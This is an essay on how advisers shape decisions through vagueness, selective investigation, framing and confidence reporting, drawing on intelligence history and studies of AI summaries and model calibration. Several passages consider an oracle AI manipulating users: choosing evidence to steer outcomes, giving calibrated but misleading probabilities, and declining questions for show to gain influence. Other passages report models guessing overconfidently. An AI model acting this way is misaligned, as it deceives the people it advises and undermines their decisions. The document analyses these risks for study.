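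Two rough categories can still work. Suppose the analyst says "low" for any threat below 30 and "high" for any threat above it. The president can't tell where in the range the threat lies and so spends an amount in the middle of that range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the threat is exactly 30, the analyst wants spending of 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The analyst prefers the result of saying "low" when the threat is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30, and so uses each word only when it is true.

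The president gets less precise advice as a result, since the same word covers threats of 31 and 95. If the analyst wanted only 5 points more than the president, three categories would be possible, with divisions at about 13 and 47. If the gap were 25 points or more, no message would be informative, and the president would do best to ignore the analyst.

In this model the vagueness comes from the difference in aims. The analyst already knows the exact level, so better sources would not help. Likewise, making an oracle more knowledgeable would not make its answers more useful to someone who had good reason to think its aims differed from their own. But the model assumes that the president knows how large the difference is. A president who wrongly believed that the analyst shared the same aim would take every number at face value and overspend by 10 points each time.

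### Choosing what to investigate

An adviser can also influence a decision without hiding anything, by choosing what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to order, whom to subpoena and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

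With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because a 30% chance of guilt is below the threshold for conviction. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get many more convictions by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates three in every seven of the innocent.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the evidence incriminates all of them. It also incriminates 30 of the 70 innocent defendants and clears the other 40. The judge therefore sees 60 defendants with incriminating evidence against them and knows that half of them are guilty. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when guilt is exactly 50% likely. If the judge needed a shade more, the prosecutor would get a shade under 60 convictions.)

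The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because the judge will convict a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30 defendants are guilty. In general, the highest possible conviction rate is the share of defendants who are guilty divided by the probability of guilt that the judge requires. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 60%. A judge who required a 90% probability of guilt would convict at most 33% of defendants, so a demanding standard of proof protects the judge well even when the prosecutor controls the evidence.

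The investigation has benefited the prosecutor but not the judge. By acquitting everyone, the judge would have decided 70 cases out of 100 correctly. With the prosecutor's evidence, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

In this example, the judge correctly believes that 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and that 40 are certainly innocent. These probabilities average to the original 30%, as they must for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%. Lowering 40 defendants from 30% to zero loses the prosecutor no convictions, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and it lets the prosecutor raise the other 60 to exactly 50%. If the judge instead punished in proportion to the probability of guilt, the total punishment would be the same whatever investigation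 the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor would gain nothing.

The example's weakest assumption is that the prosecutor must commit to an investigation and report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. They also cite tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of the health effects of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that an adviser who can't commit will never gain more than one who can, so their figure is an upper limit on what such persuasion can achieve.

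The prosecutor also needs to know how likely the judge thinks guilt is before seeing the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor wrongly believes that 40% of defendants are guilty, and so picks an investigation that incriminates two-thirds of the innocent. The judge, who knows that the true figure is 30%, calculates that a defendant with incriminating evidence is only 39% likely to be guilty, and acquits everybody. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior probability of guilt. An AI model that had learned from millions of conversations how sure people need to be before they act would be more like an experienced prosecutor.

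An oracle AI chooses what to investigate when it decides which searches or calculations to run. Requiring it to report all its results honestly would not constrain that choice, since the prosecutor follows the same rule and still chooses what to investigate. But the example requires an adviser with a preference about the outcome, and it isn't obvious that an AI model would have one.

### Describing the same facts in different words

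An adviser's wording of the evidence affects real readers, unlike the judge and the wary minister, who reason perfectly. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. They told one group of 152 that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, which had a certain result.

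A second group of 155 people saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. The outcomes were the same in both versions, since saving 200 out of 600 people means losing 400.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the reference point people use to judge outcomes. If people compare the programmes to 600 people dying, they see the 200 survivors as a gain, and people tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble. If they compare the programmes to nobody dying, they see the 400 deaths as a loss, and people tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss.

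Some of the difference may arise because people often use a number to mean "at least" that many, as when someone with four chairs says they have three. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has good reason to like that programme, and someone who reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400" has good reason to avoid it. Readers who took the numbers this way were not irrational, but the adviser's wording still changed their choice.

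Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues found a similar effect with real medical statistics in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982). They asked patients with other illnesses, radiologists and graduate students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery was riskier at first but gave a better chance of living for five years.

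| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

When people saw the figures as numbers of survivors, as in the table, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they saw the same figures as numbers of deaths. This is probably because the difference between 10 deaths during treatment and none stands out more than the difference between 90 survivors and 100. The effect was no smaller among the radiologists than among the patients.

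A surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, and either version is honest. Yet if these figures carried over to real patients, a surgeon who always talked about survival would send about a quarter more of them to surgery than a colleague who always talked about deaths. A patient who hears that 90 out of 100 survive can at least work out that 10 die, but the minister had no similar way to learn about the reports her adviser left out.

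### Where an AI summary appears

The order of information is also part of framing, and a recent experiment tested it with AI-written text. Amazon shows shoppers an AI summary of a product's customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products from the site: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags. Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy each one. They read the product description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each step, they rated the product on a five-point scale and said how likely they were to buy it.

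The researchers took each of Amazon's real summaries and reversed its judgements, which gave them a positive and a negative version. For example, a camera had fast autofocus in one version and slow autofocus in the other. Each set of reviews was also either positive or negative. The researchers randomized whether a participant saw the summary or the reviews first.

Participants moved towards the summary by 0.64 points on average. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two sources conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

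Negative summaries had far more effect than positive ones. By the same estimates, a negative summary in first place shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3. This may be partly because people already liked the products after reading the sellers' descriptions and had little room to like them more.

People have some reason to give a summary less weight when they see it after the reviews, because they learn little new from it. But the summary in this experiment often contradicted the reviews, so participants were not just ignoring repeated information. Some wrote that they trusted people over AI.

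Participants also seem to have underrated the summary's effect on them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved them more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because they asked participants which source was more helpful, not which had changed their minds. A person could find a summary unhelpful and still know that it had put them off a camera.

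Nobody in the experiment spent any money, and the reversed summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, so the size of the effect on real purchases is uncertain. Placement still matters because companies choose it. Amazon and Google put the AI summary above the material it summarises, where it has the most influence. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click on the links below, so they may never read the reviews that could have changed their minds. In a conversation with an oracle AI there may be no links to click, so its answer may be all the person reads.

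### Can an answer be neutral?

An adviser doesn't avoid these problems by reporting everything, because a long report leaves the selection to the reader, who will probably make it by reading only the first few pages. The 2002 Estimate on Iraq ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and according to the WMD Commission this made matters worse. The length discouraged officials from reading past the summary, which carried fewer caveats than the full text. It also gave the impression that there was plenty of evidence behind the summary.

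A short answer has to leave things out, and it is surprisingly hard to find a fair rule for choosing what to omit. Suppose now that eight of the minister's ten reports point towards a closure and two point against it. Anyone who read all ten would be more than 98% sure that a closure was coming, but the adviser still has room for only four.

| Reports shown | A trusting reader's belief in a closure |
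|---|---|
| Two for, two against | 50% |
| Three for, one against | 80% |
| Four for, none against | 94% |

Equal space for both sides leaves the minister completely undecided about something that is almost certain. Three reports on one side and one on the other come closest to the real proportions, but she still ends up well short of 98%, because four reports are weaker evidence than ten. An entirely one-sided selection brings her closest to the right belief about how likely a closure is, but it hides every reason for doubt, so it can't help her learn what might prove the forecast wrong.

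The adviser can do better by giving the minister a count: "Eight of our ten independent reports point towards a closure, and all ten are about equally strong." That contains everything she needs to reach 98%, so a short, neutral answer exists in this simple example. But the adviser has to judge whether the reports are independent and equally strong, and the minister can't check either judgement without going back to the reports. Before the Iraq war, the agencies often misjudged whether their reports were independent.

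Even a perfect count answers only one question. The minister may want to know whether the border will close, while a hospital on the other side wants to know whether ambulances will still get through. Which facts matter depends on the decision, so an adviser who doesn't know what the reader is deciding can't know which ones are safe to omit.

A more practical standard is to call an answer neutral if it leads the reader to the same decision as studying all the evidence would. The prosecutor's investigation fails this test in 30 cases out of 100, because the judge would have freed those 30 innocent people after seeing everything a perfect investigation could uncover. Researchers could test an oracle AI by giving its answer to one group of people and the full file to another, then comparing their decisions. But this would only work for questions where people can work through the file, which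 are not the ones where they most need an oracle.

The test would also be inconclusive where wording alone changes the decision. If 18% of patients choose radiation after reading about survivors and 44% after reading about deaths, the full evidence would not lead them to a single decision. The surgeon can give both sets of figures, but one still has to come first. An AI model that answers the same question for many people could randomize the order to avoid pushing them all in the same direction. Each patient would still see only one order, and some would have chosen differently after seeing the other.

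## What happens when advisers report how confident they are?

Even a reader with a fair selection of facts needs to know how far to rely on them. Advisers usually indicate this by reporting their confidence, such as "probably" or "70%", and that report alone can determine what the reader decides.

Suppose a company can launch a product that will gain £3 million if it succeeds and lose £2 million if it fails. If the chance of success is p, launching is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 million pounds on average, which is above zero when p is above 40%. If an adviser reports a 45% chance, the launch looks worth £250,000, but if the adviser reports 35%, it looks like a loss of £250,000. Two sensible people could easily reach those estimates from the same evidence.

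Acting is worthwhile when the chance of success is higher than the loss from failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from success. If the loss would be three times the gain, the threshold is 75%. A change in stated confidence affects the decision only if it crosses the threshold. For the product launch, a drop from 45% to 35% reverses the decision, even though a larger drop from 90% to 60% does not. An adviser who doesn't know the reader's threshold can therefore reverse a decision by rounding a number.

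### What does "a serious possibility" mean?

Advisers who use words instead of numbers may not know what probability they have conveyed. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". As Kent recounted in a 1964 article, *Words of Estimative Probability*, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind, and he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

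Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, and nobody had noticed the disagreement. Kent proposed fixing the meanings of a few terms, with "probable" at about 75% and "almost certain" at about 93%, but many analysts disliked putting odds on their judgements.

Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They told John F. Kennedy that it had a "fair" chance of success. David Gray, the general who led the review, later said that this had meant about 30%, but Kennedy seems to have taken it as encouragement. The Bay of Pigs landing collapsed within three days. The word can't be solely to blame, since the chiefs had reviewed an earlier version with a different landing site, and Kennedy had political reasons to go ahead. But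 on the company's terms, a project with a 30% chance should be turned down, which the word "fair" doesn't suggest.

American intelligence agencies have since adopted official scales. The scale printed in the 2007 Estimate on Iran had seven steps, from "remote" to "almost certainly". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, point out that "remote" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. A leader asking a question such as whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack mostly needs to know which of these is meant.

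### How likely is it, and how sure are the analysts?

A probability also doesn't show how well founded it is. One analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful polling shows a tied race, while another may say 50% because they have never looked at the race. The first has higher analytic confidence, the term intelligence agencies use for how sound a basis an analyst has for a judgement.

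Barack Obama's advisers mixed the two up in spring 2011, when they debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Most people in the room said about 80%, and a few went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided the odds were about 50/50.

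Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama could have done better with the same numbers. They compare the problem to drawing a marble from one of two urns without knowing which urn it is. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in the other, the chance of drawing red is 60%, the average of the two. A leader who finds several advisers equally believable should likewise average their estimates. The average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, well above Obama's figure. The lowest estimate also deserved less weight than the others, because it came from a team told to argue the sceptical case.

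Averaging is right only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start out thinking a country has a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns that the country's air force is holding unannounced exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but somebody who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives 84%. A leader who sees only the two estimates can't work this out.

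Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to give a single probability and say separately how far it might move if they kept looking. Suppose analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%, and a raid would gain 3 if he is there and lose 2 if he isn't. Raiding at once is worth 1.5 on average. The table uses three of their hypothetical forecasts of the analysts' estimate a month later, each of which averages 70%.

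| What the analysts may believe in a month | Average gain from waiting, before any cost of delay |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely | 0 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 0% (a 5% chance) | 0.1 |
| 100% (a 35% chance), still 70% (a 50% chance) or 0% (a 15% chance) | 0.3 |

Waiting helps only if new information might lower the estimate below the 40% threshold and so lead the president to call off a raid on the wrong house. In the first case that can't happen, so he should act now even though his analysts are far from sure. In the third case he should wait, unless the expected loss from bin Laden leaving is more than 0.3. The president could not have worked out which case he was in if his analysts had reported only "moderate confidence."

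*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, a later paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, divides analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people might disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Here they take a more favorable view of the spread of opinion that had confused Obama. When he asked Morell why his figure was so much lower, Morell said that his experience with the Iraq weapons intelligence had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism officials trusted methods that had recently worked for them. Obama would not have learned these reasons from an average of the estimates.

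A report of low confidence seems to have decided whether the United States bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told George W. Bush that the reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he could say this only "with low confidence" because the CIA couldn't find the programme's other parts. In Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and that he would not strike. Bush also had little to lose by waiting, because analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb. Israel destroyed it later that year.

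In standard decision theory Bush should have ignored the word "low", since only the probability matters to a choice that has to be made now. Many people think confidence matters morally, though, for the same reason that a jury shouldn't convict someone on a hunch, however strong. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials take confidence into account. They gave 223 students at the National War College, mostly mid-career American officers, three imaginary decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a ban on air travel. They varied the probability by 15 points and each part of analytic confidence separately, and every change affected the answers. Even when analysts expected to learn little more, disagreement among them raised average support for delay from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

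### How the doubts about Iraq disappeared

Readers can use these distinctions only if the text they receive still includes the adviser's doubts. A few days after finishing the classified 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the American agencies published a paper on the same subject. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence. In the classified text, a main finding that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes began with "We judge that". The public paper left out those words and so presented the judgment as fact.

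In the classified version, the agencies also admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons, which they estimated at 100 to 500 tons. The public version kept an estimate of a few hundred tons but left out the admission. It mentioned that some specialists thought the aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the Department of Energy's nuclear experts. The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

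Even readers of the classified version could not be sure what the agencies meant by "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that it could have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was perhaps 60% likely and most analysts agreed. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. If he is right, some of the doubt was missing before anyone edited the text.

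### Would numbers be better?

Numbers would at least have prevented Kent's misunderstanding. But many intelligence officials have resisted them because they fear making guesswork look scientific. One 2007 Estimate warned that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this fear is justified, we would expect leaders who see numbers to be more willing to take risks and less interested in more information.

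In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help another country's forces fight insurgents. Some saw the risks in words and others in numbers, with "likely" given as 65% and "very likely" as 80%. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate the plan and the idea of waiting for more information.

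Numbers made people more cautious, but the evidence for this among officials comes largely from one version of the hostage story. Among online participants, support for action was 0.45 points lower for those who saw numbers. Among 199 officials who read only that version of the hostage story, numbers lowered support for action from 5.3 to 4.5 and raised support for waiting from 3.1 to 4.1. In the main group of 208 officials, who read all three stories, support for action fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance, and it fell clearly only in that same version of the hostage story.

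That story may show why. Analysts thought the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and officers thought that, if so, they could "very likely" bring them out alive. Both phrases sound encouraging, but someone who reads 65% and 80% instead can multiply them and see that the chance of a successful rescue is only 52%. Friedman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but participants who saw numbers were no less sure of their own choices, so confusion probably wasn't the cause.

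In the second experiment, participants themselves judged how likely statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. They answered with either percentages or one of seven phrases. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower is better. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, and online participants 11% worse. Participants who used percentages chose extreme probabilities more often and were too often wrong when they did.

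The size of this effect depends on how one converts phrases into numbers. When the conversion reflected how people usually understand the phrases, the officials' gap shrank to 6%. Friedman and colleagues found no significant gap among people with better than average scores. The case for using numbers is therefore still fairly strong. They seem to help the reader, or at least do no harm, and they hurt mainly the advisers who were already the least accurate.

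### Are advisers too sure of themselves?

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 officials at four military colleges, drawn from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

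An error that large can easily change a decision. If failure would do three times as much harm as success would do good, a leader should act only when the chance of success is above 75%. An adviser's 90% would justify acting, but if such claims come true only 57% of the time, the leader should not act.

The officials knew something, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Answering 50% to every question earns a Brier score of 0.250, and 68% of the officials scored worse than that. 96% would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

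They were also too ready to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each pair of questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they came to 110%. An adviser may therefore give a plan better odds of success when asked "Will this plan work?" than when asked "Will this plan fail?".

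Before answering, a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. The trained group would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

Officials were still overconfident when they used phrases instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman found that choosing between words and numbers made little difference, which does not fit well with the 2017 result that numbers made assessors more overconfident.

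Studies of analysts' real work have found both underconfidence and overconfidence. Friedman reports that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were very overconfident at first but improved over time. A study of 99 American forecasts found too much confidence on some subjects and too little on others.

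The Canadian analysts had time to study their questions and expected others to read the answers. Friedman's officials were filling in a survey, and he presents his results as a measure of intuition only. The difference in results is probably due more to these working conditions than to nationality. Underconfidence is safer for an adviser's reputation, but it also misleads. If the true chance of success is 90% and a cautious analyst reports 70%, a leader who requires at least 75% before acting will miss a good opportunity.

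### How AI models report confidence

AI models can be badly overconfident too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it reported its confidence in words, 27% when it could decline to answer instead, and 80% when it had to choose a number, because it nearly always picked 5, the top of the scale. This resembles the 2017 finding about people who used percentages but is much more extreme. Asking a model for a number may therefore produce a less careful answer, even when the user hopes for the opposite.

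A model can also give a wrong answer when it could have said that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* covers a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If only right answers counted, any chance of being right would make a guess worthwhile.

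Some leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). With differences this large, a user who switches models can't assume that an answer is equally strong evidence that the model knows.

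A model that rarely guesses may still have little knowledge. The lowest guessing rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its overall score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, was 43, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of all questions and declined only about 9%.

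### How an AI's confidence passes to its user

People who work with a confident AI become more confident in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *As Confidence Aligns*, using a randomised experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and it stayed there after they stopped working with the AI. For most of them, this worsened the match between how sure they were and how often they were right.

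This could happen even with a perfectly calibrated AI. If a model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a user can reasonably be 90% sure of its answer. But that gives the user no reason to be more confident in an answer they work out alone the next day.

The length of an answer can have a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made them more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So even if an oracle AI honestly reports that it is 60% confident, a long, fluent explanation could leave readers more confident than that.

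In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are hard to find in online text so that the AI model would nearly always be wrong.

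In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether people wanted it or not, and the share of questions they declined fell from 35% to 1%.

The third experiment also measured people's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of questions people got right fell from 28% to 10%. Some people must have known the right answer, or been able to guess it, but accepted the AI's wrong one instead.

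Financial incentives helped only a little. Some participants in that experiment gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for typing "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Those without AI declined 21% of the questions and got 33% right, while those with AI declined 2% and got 17% right. Over the six questions, that works out to a loss of about 8 cents without AI and about 38 cents with it.

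Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. A person who has found such models reliable, and is now 76% sure of an answer, is right to give it when the threshold is 50%. The participants' mistake was more in how confident they were than in deciding to answer. It remains unclear how readily people would say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right. That situation is more common, and declining less often could be an improvement there.

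### What happens when an AI declines to answer?

One remedy is for the AI to decline to answer when it isn't sure, so that users know some questions are hard and could trust the remaining answers more. But declining also changes how people treat the advice they do get, as Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) show in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

They analysed eight personal finance decisions by each of 455 people. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI showed only "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

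Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38% with constant advice and 53% with the AI that sometimes declined to advise. Among everyone else, the figures were 73% and 68%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap among the self-rated experts arose mainly because they became less willing to accept constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those in both groups initially took the AI's advice nearly 60% of the time. This later fell to 41% with constant advice but held up, at 67%, with the AI that sometimes declined.

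Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing advice is tiring and that experts get a rest when the AI gives none. Experts whose AI sometimes declined to advise them reported less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the effect's 15 percentage points. They found no sign that experts trusted the AI's recommendations more because it sometimes declined, so most of the effect has no clear explanation yet.

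The AI in this experiment withheld advice at random, regardless of how sure it was, and its advice was sound whenever it gave any. The experts therefore became easier to influence without having any new reason to follow the advice. This helped them because the advice was right, but an AI that declined a few questions for show could gain the same influence for bad advice.

### Why an accurate probability can still mislead

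Even if an oracle AI overcame all these problems and reported perfectly calibrated probabilities, so that events it gave a 41% chance happened 41% of the time, it could still steer a decision by choosing what to base those probabilities on.

Suppose the company from the start of this section is considering 100 products, each with the same £3 million gain and £2 million loss. Fifty are strong, with a 60% chance of success, and fifty are weak, with a 10% chance. An adviser who can tell the two kinds apart reports 60% for the strong ones and 10% for the weak ones. The company launches the fifty strong products, thirty of which succeed, and makes £50 million.

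Now suppose the adviser wants more launches. It leaves out the evidence that 30 of the weak products are weak, and describes them in the same terms as the 50 strong ones. Of these 80 products, 33 will succeed, so the adviser reports a 41% chance of success for each, and 10% for each of the other 20. Both figures are perfectly calibrated. But 41% is just above the threshold, so the company launches all 80 and makes only £5 million.

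| | Tells the two kinds apart | Mixes in 30 weak products |
|---|---|---|
| Products launched | 50 | 80 |
| Successes | 30 | 33 |
| Failures | 20 | 47 |
| Company's profit | £50 million | £5 million |

The adviser's 41% forecasts would come true 41% of the time, so checking their calibration would reveal no problem. Their Brier score would be worse, at about 0.21 instead of 0.17, but the company would recognise 0.21 as bad only if it had the better forecasts for comparison.

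An adviser can also report an accurate probability but leave out a consequence that should change the decision. Suppose it correctly gives a product a 45% chance of success, but doesn't mention that failure would also force a recall costing £4 million. Failure would cost £6 million in all, which raises the threshold for launching from 40% to 67%. The company sees 45%, launches, and can expect to lose almost £2 million.

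## How do the people being advised bend the advice?

The adviser that described weak products in the same terms as strong ones did so because it wanted more launches. An adviser with no view on launches might slant its forecasts in the same way if it knew the company's director was keen to launch. The director would then hear their own opinion repeated and might mistake it for independent support.

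Scholars of intelligence call this politicization, the shaping of intelligence judgements to fit the policy preferences of leaders or of the analysts themselves. Much of the thinking about it comes from the political scientists Joshua Rovner and Richard Betts and from Paul Pillar, who worked at the CIA for 28 years. Pillar was the senior intelligence officer for the Near East before the Iraq war, so he knows the subject firsthand but isn't a detached judge of it.

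### From orders to hints

The crudest way to bend advice is to order a change. In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) calls it direct politicization when leaders step in to change a particular conclusion, rewarding analysts who comply and threatening those who don't. Curlee describes an example from Baghdad in 2005, when she was a junior CIA analyst. A general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He told her to print the rest because he was due to speak to the president in an hour, and she did.

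In *The Perils of Politicization*, Pillar argues that orders like this are uncommon and often fail. They are easier to refuse because analysts know they are improper and that any fair observer would agree. He thinks most politicization happens without an order. Analysts can tell what leaders want to hear by listening to their speeches and seeing how they received the last report.

Knowing what a leader wants influences advisers most when the evidence is evenly balanced. In August 1964, analysts at the National Security Agency had to decide from unclear intercepted messages whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". Lyndon Johnson's administration wanted to announce an attack, and the analysts reported one. The incident led to the congressional resolution that opened the way to full-scale war in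 Vietnam, but later research suggests that no attack took place.

Pillar also describes how managers ask tougher questions about drafts that leaders won't like and send them back for further work more often. The leader then receives a one-sided selection of honest papers, like the minister who saw only four of her adviser's ten reports.

Leaders can produce the same effect by choosing which questions to ask. George W. Bush's administration repeatedly asked the agencies to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. As with the follow-up articles in the President's Daily Brief, officials could easily forget that their own interest had produced so much material.

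### Keeping access and pressing a cause

Intelligence chiefs may also adjust a judgement so that leaders will keep listening to them. Rovner, in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*, calls this "soft politicization". In 1969 Richard Nixon's administration wanted the Senate to approve a missile-defence system, and it pressed Richard Helms, who ran the CIA, to exaggerate what a new Soviet missile could do. Many analysts were sceptical, but Helms made sure the published estimates matched the administration's position. He later said that if he had resisted, he would have lost the argument and the agency would have suffered permanent damage.

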